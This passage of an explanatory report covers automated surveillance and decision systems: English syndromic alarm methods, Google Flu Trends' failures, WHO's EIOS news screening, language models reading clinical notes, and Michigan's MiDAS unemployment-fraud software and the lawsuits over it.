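RAMMIE's earlier warnings mean more work for staff. It raised false alarms on 4.7% of days, compared with 1.9% for Farrington Flexible, so for every 1,000 counts on an ordinary day, analysts would have 47 false alarms to dismiss instead of 19. Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on what anyone can do with two or three extra days and how quickly analysts escalate. If they wait for an alarm to repeat before taking it seriously, and RAMMIE doesn't repeat it the next day, they can easily lose the time they gained.

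The test may exaggerate the difference between the two methods, sometimes in RAMMIE's favour and sometimes against it. The researchers fed Farrington Flexible rolling seven-day totals because it was built for weekly data, and these totals dilute a sudden rise. Some of the RAMMIE alarms counted as false were probably responses to simulated seasonal epidemics, which staff might well want to know about. But the researchers had also given RAMMIE a correction for long-term trends that the live version lacked. Without it, RAMMIE raised far more false alarms in some series that were already rising.

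### What each data source can detect

To see which data sources would detect different kinds of outbreak, Colón-González and colleagues simulated a national flu pandemic resembling that of 2009 and an outbreak of cryptosporidiosis, a parasitic disease that causes diarrhea, from a water supply contaminated for three days. They estimated how many sick people would contact each service, added these numbers to realistic background counts and ran RAMMIE on the totals. An outbreak counted as detected after three consecutive days of alarms.

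| Data source | Medium flu pandemic: days to detection | Large water outbreak in a city: share detected | Medium water outbreak in a city: share detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family doctors, working hours | 61 | 84% | 24% |
| Family doctors, out of hours | 81 | 95% | 33% |
| Telephone helpline | 79 | 52% | 0% |
| Emergency departments | 87 | 0% | 0% |

Every source eventually detected every flu pandemic, but some were slower. About 12,600 people had symptoms when the family doctors' data showed the medium pandemic, and about 111,000 did by the time the emergency departments' data showed it. Much of that gap came from poor coverage, since the system included only 7% of emergency care. With full coverage, emergency departments would have detected the pandemic at 56 days, the same as family doctors. The network has since grown from about 30 departments to 150, so it should now be better at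 detecting flu.

More coverage would not help with the water outbreaks. The researchers assumed that only about one infected person in 10,000 would go to an emergency department, and at that rate even complete data contained no detectable rise. The result depends heavily on this assumption, which is based partly on expert opinion.

Family doctors' data did better, but an outbreak needed 700 to 1,300 people with symptoms before the best source in each area had an even chance of detecting it. Detecting an outbreak that small took 18 or 19 days, and Colón-González and colleagues doubted that such a late warning would be useful. In their 2025 history, Smith and colleagues accept that the service is unlikely to add much for small local outbreaks of stomach illness. They prefer to concentrate on signs such as a general rise in vomiting that suggests norovirus.

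When an incident is already known, staff can choose the data source that suits the disease. *Developing a syndromic surveillance tool to support the epidemiological investigation* describes how UKHSA did this when children developed hepatitis with no known cause. The team chose emergency departments after considering where such children would probably seek care and whether that service had suitable diagnostic codes. This source was useless for the water outbreaks.

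### A machine-learning assistant

Sorting 100 alarms a day, the usual number at the time, takes trained people. Lake and colleagues therefore tested whether a machine-learning model could help, using the records of all 67,505 alarms. Their preferred model, naive Bayes, learns how often each feature of an alarm occurs with each decision. It then combines the features as if they were independent:

P(decision given the features) ∝ P(decision) × P(feature 1 given the decision) × P(feature 2 given the decision) × …

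The model issued 32 of the 62 alerts that staff had issued, and classed 22 of the others as "Monitor" and 8 as "No-action". It also issued 72 alerts where staff had not. Its overall accuracy was 99.1%, slightly worse than the 99.3% that a program would get by dismissing every alarm.

Even this overstates how well the model could replace people, because its inputs included the analyst's scores, the consultant's scores and whether the analyst had called in a consultant. People had already done much of the sorting. Lake and colleagues say the model should only support decisions. They suggest showing analysts a set of probabilities, such as 1% Alert, 3% Monitor and 96% No-action, which could help to train new staff. But "No-action" would almost always have the highest probability, which might make it easier to dismiss an alarm carelessly. Elliot and colleagues in 2024 and Smith and colleagues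 in 2025 still described machine learning mainly as a future development.

As with fraud models, the labels only record past decisions, and Lake and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows for certain which alarms should have been alerts. They have some confidence in the procedure because nearly all the recorded features were statistically related to the decisions. This shows that staff were fairly consistent, which is expected when the scores feed into the decision, but they could still have been consistently wrong.

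### Evaluating people and software together

Morbey, Smith and colleagues (2021), members of the English team, argue in *Evaluating multi-purpose syndromic surveillance systems* that testing the algorithm alone can't establish how well their service works, because an alarm is only one step. People must also collect the data, group the symptoms, interpret the alarm and act on it. An outbreak can be missed at any of these steps. Human review should improve precision but take time and perhaps reduce sensitivity.

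Suppose the software raises an alarm for 90% of outbreaks, analysts escalate 80% of those alarms, and consultants act on 90% of what they receive. The service responds to about 65% of outbreaks, but a study of the algorithm alone would report 90%. Such a study can also underestimate how many outbreaks the service responds to, because analysts sometimes add events that the software missed.

To evaluate the whole service, researchers need a list of real events and a matching list of detections. Morbey and colleagues explain why both are hard to compile. A flu season has no exact start date, and there may be no independent record of a bad week for hay fever. Many symptom groups also cover several diseases, so an alarm for fever may be a correct detection of flu and a false alarm for measles. What counts as a detection also depends on the purpose, because staff following a known incident will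 care about a small local rise that would not justify an early warning.

They propose measuring each type of event separately, and each stage of the service as well as the whole. Services would also keep a database of past events and detections and repeat the evaluation regularly. This asks a lot of a small team, but it is a good plan because the argument that a service is too complex for simple measures could otherwise become an excuse for not measuring it. After the Olympics, the Health Protection Agency planned to assess outbreaks detected, false alarms and missed outbreaks "where possible". Its initial findings were mainly that users liked the bulletins, that 94% arrived on time and that the systems had picked up some real changes, such as a rise in asthma just before the Games.

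*Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system* (Simms, Charlett and colleagues, 2025) describes how the agency adapted Farrington Flexible during the COVID-19 pandemic to give each of 316 local authorities a daily red, amber or green rating based on positive tests. An area turned red if cases passed the threshold on at least two of the last 14 days, or exceeded the expected number on at least 12 of them. In late summer 2020, red areas got priority for extra testing and contact tracing.

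In March 2021, secondary schools began testing pupils regularly. When the initial surge in testing subsided, the share of positive tests rose and more areas turned red, more because testing had changed than because the disease had. When staff removed the adjustment for the number of tests, at least one area they examined went from red to green. Simms and colleagues could not calculate the system's sensitivity or specificity, because nobody knew when and where infections had actually surged.

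### Alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond less carefully to alarms after many false ones. The English service has the conditions for it, since staff dismissed or only monitored more than 1,000 alarms for every alert they issued. Alarm fatigue also makes it harder to choose a threshold. Morbey and colleagues list a low threshold as a possible cause of both false alarms and missed outbreaks, because it can produce more alarms than staff can analyze.

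The scored questions are one protection, since an analyst must at least look at an alarm to answer them. But staff left some scores blank for about 1,700 alarms, and Lake and colleagues suspect that experts sometimes went straight to a decision. The consultant is another protection, but only for alarms that the analyst passes on, and consultants' scores exist for fewer than 1% of alarms.

Good working conditions probably help too. During the Games, two teams alternated four days on and four days off, with written handovers. Several members of the present team have stayed for more than 20 years. In Lake and colleagues' data, analysts' experience had little connection with their decisions. This could mean that the procedure keeps newcomers and veterans consistent, or just that everyone dismisses nearly every alarm.

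The best safeguard may be that real outbreaks tend to persist. If an analyst wrongly dismisses an alarm on Monday, another may follow on Tuesday, perhaps from a different data source, and laboratories may report the disease independently. This works for a flu epidemic, with a delay of a few days, but less well for a brief local outbreak that triggers a single alarm.

Staff entered a decision in the audit database for only 592 of the 67,505 alarms, and Lake and colleagues treated the other 66,913 as "No-action". This makes it hard for an auditor to check whether analysts are missing things, because a blank entry doesn't show whether somebody considered the alarm carefully or barely glanced at it.

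A second epidemiologist could review a sample of dismissed alarms, without knowing the original decision, to estimate how often analysts dismiss real problems. The sample would need to be large, because even if analysts had missed as many true alerts as they issued, a random check of 1,000 dismissed alarms would find only about one. Checking mainly alarms with high scores would be more efficient, but it could not measure mistakes among those with low scores. UKHSA could also add simulated outbreaks to the data that analysts see, as researchers already do when they test algorithms, and count how many are referred to a consultant. It would need a safeguard to prevent teams from being sent to investigate the simulated outbreaks.

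## Google Flu Trends and systems that read news and clinical notes

The American and English services mostly count people who have contacted a health service. Many others only search for their symptoms online, and a newspaper may report a cluster of deaths before any government does. Companies and public bodies have built systems that use online searches and news reports, and researchers are testing whether language models, the technology behind chatbots, can find signs of an outbreak in doctors' notes.

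Google launched Google Flu Trends, the best-known of these systems, in November 2008 to estimate flu activity from web searches. The CDC already published the share of doctors' visits that were for flu-like illness, but with a delay of one to two weeks. Google estimated the same number about a day after each week ended. The company ran the system itself and kept the model proprietary.

### How Google chose the search terms

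Google counted how often Americans made each of the 50 million most common searches every week. Software compared each search with CDC's flu figures for 2003 to 2007 and kept the 45 that tracked them best, according to Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, describe the model, which was a straight line on the log-odds scale:

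log-odds(flu-like share of visits) = a + b × log-odds(flu-related share of searches)

The log-odds of a share p is log(p ÷ (1 − p)). Software fitted a and b to past data with CDC's figures as the labels, so this was a simple machine-learning model.

Google fitted the model without one flu season, then tested it on that season. The model did about as well as on the other seasons, which suggested that it had not overfitted the data. But with 50 million candidate searches and fewer than 200 weeks of data, some searches will match flu by coincidence, and many more will match because they peak in winter. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) report in *The Parable of Google Flu* that the developers had to weed out searches about high school basketball. Testing on another winter can't expose that kind of mistake, because high school basketball is played every winter.

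### Missing one pandemic wave and doubling a flu season

A new flu virus, H1N1, reached the United States in spring 2009. Google Flu Trends barely registered it. Three years later, a rebuilt version greatly overestimated an ordinary flu season. Olson and colleagues, some of whom worked at New York City's health department, compared the peaks:

| Place and period | Peak in official data | Google's estimate |
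|---|---|---|
| United States, spring 2009 | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| New York City, spring 2009 | 14.3% | 1.4% |
| United States, 2012–13 | 6.1% | 10.6% |
| New York City, 2012–13 | 5.9% | 12.7% |

The New York rows give a less exact comparison than the national ones because the city's official figures cover emergency departments, while Google scaled its estimates to CDC's wider sample of visits. Still, a health official relying on Google in spring 2009 would have seen almost no sign of flu while one in seven of the city's emergency visits was for flu-like illness. Google wasn't faster either, since New York's emergency data arrived within about a day.

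Cook and colleagues, three at Google and one at CDC, traced the 2009 failure to the model's search terms. Searches about complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia, including symptoms of those complications, made up 48% of the model's search volume, while searches about flu symptoms made up only 8%. In 2009, people searched for the complications less than expected. The virus had also arrived in spring, and people may describe their illness differently outside winter. The model left out "swine flu", a popular search, because searches for it had not tracked flu in earlier years. From March to August, the correlation between Google's estimates and CDC's figures was 0.29, compared with 0.91 before the pandemic.

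This is model drift, in which a fitted model gets worse because the relationship it learned has changed. Suppose flu searches used to double whenever flu visits doubled. If alarming news then makes healthy people search too, searches can double while illness stays the same, and the model will estimate about twice as much flu. The article *Social media* gives news coverage as one explanation for the later overestimates.

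Lazer and colleagues put more of the blame on Google's changes to its search engine. In 2011 it began suggesting additional searches, and in 2012 it began offering possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. Both changes could produce flu-related searches that nobody would otherwise have made. Google made them to improve its search engine, and the people who did the work had no reason to think about disease surveillance.

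Google rebuilt the model in September 2009 with about 160 search terms, mostly about flu symptoms. The new version had a correlation of 0.95 with CDC's figures for the first pandemic wave, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because Google had fitted the model to the same months. Google also replaced its published history with the new model's estimates, so later viewers would have seen a curve that followed the spring wave fairly well, even though the live system had missed it.

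The rebuilt model also failed, in 2012–13. Its national estimates crossed the epidemic threshold eight weeks before the official data did, peaked three weeks late, and overestimated the peak by 74%. They still accounted for 90% of the weekly variation in CDC's figures that season, because correlation measures whether two sets of figures rise and fall together and is little affected by differences in their size. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise the 90% figure for a system with errors this large.

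Lazer and colleagues found that Google's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, and that even three-week-old CDC data predicted current flu better. Flu activity usually changes gradually, so the level two weeks ago is a decent forecast of the level today. Combining CDC's data with Google's worked better than using either alone, so the searches did contain some useful information. Google could have tested its estimates against older CDC data before launch, and buyers should ask anybody selling an early-warning system for the same comparison.

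Google recalibrated the model again for the 2013–14 season, according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*. It closed the public website in 2015 and let outside groups use its data to build their own models. People could catch these errors because CDC kept publishing an independent count every week. If health departments had replaced that count with Google's cheaper estimate, nobody could have measured the drift, and Google would have had no labels to correct it.

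### How analysts use EIOS

The World Health Organization (WHO) leads the main system for reading outbreak news, Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), which it developed with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. More than 110 countries now use EIOS, according to *WHO upgrades its public health intelligence system to boost global health security*, EMPHNET's repost of a WHO announcement.

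EIOS collects articles from around 15,000 public sources, including news sites, social media and scientific papers. According to *Epidemic intelligence data of Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever, European Region, 2012 to 2022*, software sorts the articles into more than 600 categories, such as diseases and public health measures, and identifies the places mentioned in each article. Each team of analysts sets up a "board", a saved set of filters that determines which articles the team sees.

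These systems use filters instead of the numerical threshold found in count-based alarm methods, and people make the first real judgement. In Britain, EIOS translates and sorts the articles, then scientists go through them every weekday. The scientists also check about 50 other sources by hand. UKHSA's *Epidemic intelligence activities* describes how they look for official confirmation and record each report with a confidence rating. They then ask, for example, whether the event is unusual and whether it could cross borders.

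Staff at the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's national public health institute, tested how much of this reading was worthwhile. *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework* (Martín-Sánchez, Esquevin and colleagues, 2026) reports on two weeks in July 2023, when the duty officer read the team's usual board, which drew on 56 sources, and an evaluator read one that drew on more than 1,000. The team reported 20 health threats during that time.

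| | Usual board | Larger board |
|---|---|---|
| Articles to read | 1,138 | 35,546 |
| Reported threats it contained that day | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Threats per 1,000 articles | 13.2 | 0.5 |

Reading another 34,408 articles would have added one threat. Threats appeared on the larger board a median of half a day sooner, but the team took a median of two days to get a threat into a report, partly because of days off. The officer had to verify each item and present it at a daily meeting, where the team decided whether to report it. Speeding up those steps looks like a more promising way to warn people sooner than adding sources.

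The sensitivity figures of 75% and 80% are probably too high. They are based only on the 20 threats the team reported, so they leave out any threat that everybody missed. Martín-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that detection sometimes depended on who was on duty.

The evaluators also found a fault unrelated to classification. Of the 56 sources on the usual board, 21 were inactive, but EIOS had marked only five of them as inactive. The other 16 had delivered no articles for months. An analyst would not notice this from the board, because a source that has stopped working looks the same as one with nothing to report. The evaluators recommended revising the board and repeating such checks regularly.

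Germany's results may not apply to teams that filter by disease rather than by source. South Korea's disease agency screened 99,945 articles between June and October 2023 and identified 425 events, or about one for every 235 articles. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea* that the agency found eight of these events an average of 20 days before WHO officially listed them. That shows EIOS can be quicker than waiting for official lists, though WHO may have known of some of the events well before listing them.

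The effect of the warnings is less clear. Over six months, the German team reported 223 threats or updates, 27 of which reached the weekly teleconference with state health authorities. Only two of the six officers agreed that threats found with EIOS led to public health action, partly because they disagreed about what counts as action.

### Who detected COVID-19 first

Companies and journalists have often credited AI with detecting COVID-19 before people did. BlueDot, a Canadian company that sells outbreak warnings, says it identified the outbreak on 31 December 2019 and sent an alert nine days before WHO. HealthMap, an automated system at Boston Children's Hospital, was a day earlier than BlueDot, according to Fortune (2020). The news agency AP and *The World Health Organization's public health intelligence activities during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Togami, Griffith and colleagues, 2022),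 a history by WHO staff, give enough dates to check these claims.

| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 December | Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, warns former classmates in an online group |
| 30 December, around 7 p.m. in New York | Marjorie Pollack, an epidemiologist, is already preparing an alert after a contact emails her a post about a Wuhan health agency notice |
| 30 December, 11:12 p.m. in Boston | HealthMap sends an automated alert |
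| About 30 minutes later | Pollack's organization, ProMED, sends a more detailed report |
| 31 December | WHO staff find a media statement about the cases, and EIOS picks up ProMED's report |
| 31 December | BlueDot sends its alert |

HealthMap sent the first public alert outside China, but it was reacting to an existing news report (Pulitzer Center, 2020). Doctors had noticed the patients and a health agency had written a notice before any of these systems had text to process. Finding text about an outbreak that people have already detected is useful, but it is a much smaller achievement than detecting a new disease.

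HealthMap rated the news 3 out of 5 for seriousness in a one-line alert, and its researchers took days to recognize how important it was. Pollack had started work about four hours before the alert went out. EIOS picked up a report that ProMED's volunteers had written.

WHO's staff also found the statement on 31 December, so BlueDot's nine-day lead over WHO can't refer to when WHO found out. BlueDot may be comparing its alert to clients with a later public announcement by WHO. HealthMap's apparent one-day lead over WHO is doubtful too, because 11:12 p.m. on 30 December in Boston was just after noon on 31 December in Wuhan and in Manila, where WHO has its regional office. Nobody can say which came first without knowing what time WHO's staff found the statement.

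### Language models and clinical notes

Keyword searches handle negation and conditional statements badly. A search for "vomiting" may count a patient whose notes read "no vomiting", and a search for difficulty breathing may count a patient who was only told to use an inhaler if breathing becomes difficult. Language models take account of the surrounding words, so they should make fewer of these mistakes.

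McMurry, Phelan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Symptom Identification From Clinical Text*, tested how well language models identify respiratory symptoms in emergency-department notes. Experts read 613 notes and marked which of 11 symptoms each patient had. The researchers used 103 of the notes to choose instructions for four models, then tested the models on 202 more from Boston Children's Hospital. They tested the best one, GPT-4, on the remaining 308, from 21 emergency departments in Indiana. For comparison, they looked for symptoms in the diagnosis codes that hospitals record at discharge.

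They scored each method with F1, which combines precision and sensitivity and is low if either is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity)

GPT-4 scored 91.4% in Boston and 94.0% in Indiana, while the diagnosis codes scored 45.1% and 26.9%. The models were not trained on either site's notes, which matters for a national system because hospitals write notes differently.

These are good results for reading notes, and newer models would probably do better. But diagnosis codes are a weak baseline, and the study did not compare the models with keyword searches like those in ESSENCE. All the patients had a COVID-19 diagnosis, and the researchers chose notes so that even rare symptoms appeared often.

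Precision would be lower on ordinary notes, where these symptoms are less common. This is less damaging for surveillance, because a steady number of false positives raises the baseline and needn't trigger an alarm. It would be more serious if staff were using the model to find individual patients with a rare disease.

A system that was better at reading clinical notes might have helped New York identify the sick children whom hospitals logged under "school incident", if their notes described vomiting. It would not have helped with outbreaks in which very few people went to an emergency department. McMurry and colleagues worked only with stored notes, so no health department acted on the system's mistakes or had to correct them.

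Government agencies have mostly been testing language models too. UKHSA's *Evaluating Large Language Models for Public Health* (2024) found that performance varied widely between tasks. Every model with freely available weights had an F1 score above 80% at recognizing stomach illness in text, but below 60% at classifying contacts between people. A single accuracy figure for "AI in public health" would therefore be a poor guide to performance on any particular task.

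UKHSA later tested whether models could find reports of food poisoning in online restaurant reviews. Epidemiologists labeled more than 3,000 reviews by hand to provide the correct answers, according to *UKHSA tests AI for investigating foodborne illness outbreaks* (Say, 2025). Reviews could reveal cases that medical records miss, because most people with food poisoning never see a doctor. But UKHSA's *How we are pioneering artificial intelligence applications in public health* (2025) acknowledges that the agency must solve problems with data access and quality before using the method widely. Review sites can change their rules or design at any time, as Google did with its search engine, and unhappy customers may blame the wrong meal.

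For outbreak news, the Joint Research Centre's *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential* (2026) reports exploratory work in which AI helped combine scattered information faster than manual review. That work had also not reached real-world use. BlueDot already uses language models commercially and says its software scans more than 300,000 articles a day in over 130 languages. A health agency thinking of buying the service would also need to know how many alerts it sends, how many prove right and which outbreaks it missed.

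WHO launched a new version of EIOS with some AI functions in October 2025, and had planned to leave the more advanced AI analysis for later releases. The German evaluation covered the old version, so it can't show whether the new functions reduce analysts' reading or hide articles they needed to see. WHO's Berlin hub wants every country to be able, by 2030, to detect and understand new health threats within 24 hours of their appearance (WHO, 2026). In the German evaluation, the median time from a threat's first appearance in a source to the team's report was one day, even with days off excluded, which would use up the whole 24 hours.

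## Michigan's unemployment insurance system: fraud findings made by software

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software that could flag a claimant, issue a finding of fraud, impose a fine and start collecting the money before any official had looked at the case. In disease surveillance, by contrast, a person nearly always decides what an alarm means.

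Michigan's unemployment system owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to an explainer by University of Michigan STPP (2024), a technology policy program. Around that time, state auditors found that the state's unemployment agency may have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years. Gilman reports that the agency bought a $47 million computer system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), and laid off a third of its staff, including nearly all its fraud investigators.

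### From a missing reply to a fraud finding

MiDAS was not a machine-learning model. It matched claimants' records against employers' records and then applied "logic trees", branching rules that the agency supplied. The clearest account of it is a 2020 ruling in a lawsuit by five claimants, *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, which calls MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The process ran as follows:

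1. MiDAS found a discrepancy between the wages an employer had paid and the benefits a person had claimed, and sent the person a questionnaire. People who had chosen electronic notices had 10 days to answer, and people who used paper had 14.
2. If no answer came, the rules required a finding that the person had intentionally misled the agency. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the person also indicated that any mistake was unintentional.
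3. MiDAS, usually at night, recorded the finding and issued notices demanding repayment plus a penalty of two to four times the overpayment.
4. If the person did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS sent a demand that included interest. The agency then took tax refunds and, if those didn't cover the debt, part of the person's wages.

MiDAS could not judge whether a claimant intended to commit fraud, but its rules treated a failure to respond as proof of intent. Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the five claimants, did not answer a questionnaire about whether she had quit her job. The agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380.

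Some discrepancies arose only from how the agency calculated weekly income. Claimants reported their earnings week by week, but employers often reported a total for the quarter. According to a 2018 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, MiDAS spread that total evenly over the quarter, even if the claimant had truthfully reported no income in some weeks. If a woman was out of work for eight weeks and then earned $780 a week for the remaining five, MiDAS would count her $3,900 as $300 in each of the 13 weeks, and she would appear to have hidden $300 in every week she claimed benefits. Australia's Robodebt scheme also relied on averaged income.

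Khadija Cole, another claimant, received a notice stating that she had earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 weeks. The court treated the identical amounts as evidence of income spreading. The agency charged her an $18,824 penalty and required her to repay $4,706 in benefits.

The averaging policy came from CSG Government Solutions, a consulting company hired by the state, which recommended it for cases where the employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible figures. CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because the penalties seemed too harsh. But it wanted an examiner to review each decision the software recommended, and it wanted the questionnaire to set out the evidence and the possible penalties. The agency adopted neither safeguard. Its new form also dropped the old form's warning that failing to reply would lead to a fraud finding.

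CSG's version of human review might not have helped much. Examiners would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with the software but not to agree with it, which is likely to encourage automation bias. In practice, staff did handle some MiDAS cases, but they applied the same logic trees. Because they also had to find fraud whenever a reply was missing, they couldn't correct the software for doing so.

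### How many findings the agency reversed

The best-known figure about MiDAS is that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong. It comes from an early review in which the agency, working with the US Department of Labor, concluded that 20,965 of 22,427 cases decided by the computer were not fraud (Michigan Building Trades, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims*, 2017). News reports and court opinions have often credited the review to the state's Auditor General.

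The agency later reviewed every case from October 2013 to August 2015 in which it had imposed a fraud penalty and the person had not appealed. It published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

| How the agency made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
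| All | 62,784 | about 70% |

The precision of the fully automated findings was therefore about 15%, and that of the findings involving staff was about 56%, so almost half of the findings involving staff were also rejected on review. Human involvement probably explains some of the difference, but the review can't show how much, because cases were not assigned to investigators at random and those that reached them may have been stronger to begin with.

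The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended fraud. It had an obvious interest in describing its errors this way, but MiDAS may have been much better at finding overpayments than at finding fraud. Even so, people who had made honest mistakes owed five times the overpayment.

*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report on the cases involving staff, states that income averaging accounted for 72% of the reversals, because the US Department of Labor had since disallowed the practice. Reviewers reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly wages, and employers often didn't. Some of the people accused may have hidden earnings, but the agency could no longer prove it. In another 7.5% of reversals, the agency had received relevant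 information after its decision and had not acted on it.

By the end of the review, the agency was refunding $20.8 million. The state also dropped criminal charges against 186 people, according to Gilman. Reviewers did not look for fraud that MiDAS had missed.

### Why the right to appeal failed

The US Constitution forbids states from taking someone's property without "due process of law", so a state must generally tell people what it accuses them of and let them answer before it acts. In 1969, the US Supreme Court required notice and a hearing before wages could be garnished. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), it required a hearing before an agency stops welfare payments.

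In other cases, courts decide how much process is due using a balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). They weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of a wrong decision and how much another safeguard would reduce it, and the government's interests, including cost. Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluation as Due Process* that the test implicitly requires agencies to evaluate automated systems. This seems right, since a court can't weigh the risk of error if nobody has measured it. Michigan published its error rates only after it had switched off automatic decisions.

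Before a state takes a person's federal tax refund to recover fraudulently obtained unemployment benefits, federal law also requires it to notify the person, allow them 60 days to present evidence, and consider that evidence.

A claimant in Michigan could ask the agency to reconsider a fraud finding, then go to an administrative law judge, an appeals commission and finally the state courts. All of these steps depended on protesting within 30 days. People who missed the questionnaire often missed the notice too, because both went to the same online account or old address. By the time the agency took a tax refund, the deadline had passed. The agency did not mention in its notices that it could accept a late appeal for a good reason.

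The agency sent Michelle Davison its first notice in October 2014, but she had moved, and the post office returned it. She gave the agency her new address in December, but it never sent the questionnaire again. She said she first learned of the fraud finding when the government intercepted her 2015 tax refund. She won a late appeal in May 2017.

An agency that searches old claims needs a more reliable way to reach people than an account they used while unemployed. Michigan's agency could fairly reply that claimants had agreed to check their accounts and keep their addresses current, and Cahoo admitted deleting its emails without reading the letters they referred to. But she had stopped claiming benefits in 2013, and she said the emails were generic and did not suggest anything important.

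Appeals resolved only 4,955 of the fraud cases from the period, about 7% of the total. Michigan's agency later reversed 70% of the findings that nobody had appealed, so the low number of appeals was not evidence that the decisions were sound.

### The lawsuits and who paid

The United Auto Workers union, a legal center and several accused claimants sued agency officials in federal court in 2015. They wanted the process changed. Associated Press' *Michigan settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud cases* (2017) notes that they sought no damages. The agency switched off its automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. In the settlement, described in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), it agreed to send fraud findings by mail as well as email, obtain wage records that it could match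 to particular weeks, delay collection during an appeal, and review its old findings. Michigan then passed a law against basing fraud findings solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

Compensation took much longer. The agency demanded $19,910 from Grant Bauserman and took his tax refund in June 2015, even though he had protested on time. It later accepted that he had been eligible for benefits and returned the money. He filed a class action against the agency in September 2015.

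In 2019, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the time limit for suing ran from the day the agency first took someone's money. The ruling let Bauserman's claim proceed but excluded anyone whose money the agency had first taken before 9 March 2015, six months before he sued.

The same court returned to the case in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) and decided by four votes to three that people could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights. The majority reasoned that people must be able to enforce the rights the constitution guarantees if "our Constitution is to function". It made exceptions where the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or where that branch already provides an adequate remedy. The dissenters objected mainly that only the legislature may create this right to damages. The court had to assume that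 Bauserman's allegations were true, so it did not rule on whether MiDAS had violated anyone's rights.

The state settled for $20 million three months later, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. Of the roughly 40,000 people the agency had accused, about 3,200 qualified for a share, according to Bridge Michigan (2024). Their lawyer said they would all recover more than they had lost, with extra for those who had suffered serious hardship. Some of the others had never paid the agency anything, but people whose money it had collected early also got no share, however badly it had treated them. The judge acknowledged this exclusion when he praised a "100 percent settlement or better" for those the lawyers could represent under the 2019 ruling, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024).

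Cahoo and the other claimants sued the contractors and individual officials instead. FAST Enterprises, which configured MiDAS, argued that it had only followed the agency's instructions. In 2020, the federal district court let the case against FAST and CSG continue, finding the claimants' injuries "fairly traceable" to both companies, a much lower standard than legal responsibility. The companies settled in 2024 for $120,000 and $60,000, according to Gilman. FAST's lawyers maintained that the claimants had conceded the company was not responsible for any of the harm, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*.

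The officials paid nothing. Sharon Moffett-Massey, who ran the agency for much of the MiDAS period, moved to "special projects" in January 2017, according to the Associated Press (2017). In 2023, a federal appeals court granted her and another supervisor immunity, which protects officials unless they violate a right that was already clearly established. The court explained in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (published by FindLaw) that the remaining claimants were no longer receiving benefits when the agency accused them, and that they had received some notice and a chance to appeal months or years before they lost any money. *Goldberg* did not clearly cover that situation. The court left open whether the questionnaires and notices were lawful.

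The agency has since agreed to a $55 million settlement of a similar complaint, over ordering people to repay benefits before it had dealt with their protests or appeals, according to its *What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement* (2024).

### AI and food assistance in 2026

A different department, Michigan's Department of Health and Human Services, now uses AI to check food-assistance cases. David Knezek, its chief operating officer, told state senators in March 2026 that staff could review only a small number of cases by hand. The tool can scan every case before the money goes out and flag those most likely to contain a payment error. It runs on Vertex AI, a Google platform for generative AI and machine learning, according to Michigan Advance's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026).

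The pressure is again financial, because a federal law now makes states pay a share of food benefits that depends on their payment error rate. That rate does not count people whom a state wrongly turns away, so the department could make more of those mistakes without raising its official rate. Knezek also told the senators that the tool would target the cases "most likely for fraud". The federal rate doesn't measure fraud, and MiDAS did its worst damage by treating errors as fraud.

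The department says the tool only flags discrepancies and eligibility staff remain responsible for every decision. It also says it uses state-approved software within a secure system, restricts access to applicants' data, and tells applicants that it may verify their information through data matching and review. When Michigan Advance asked whether applicants knew about the AI, the department cited this general notice.

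Leaving decisions to staff and checking cases before payment are both improvements on MiDAS. Gilman told Michigan Advance that reviewers must also understand the tool's limits, or they will defer to it too readily. She asked how well the department had tested it and warned that agencies too often turn benefit recipients into "guinea pigs". The department's list of safeguards includes no error rate or count of how often staff reject a flag.

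Jennifer Lord, one of the lawyers in the Bauserman case, worries that private companies end up writing the rules when a state has them design such a system. She also points out that people who apply for benefits may have no computer and little access to a lawyer, so a short deadline for challenging a decision is hard to meet.

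## Robodebt in Australia: unlawful debts and ignored tribunal rulings

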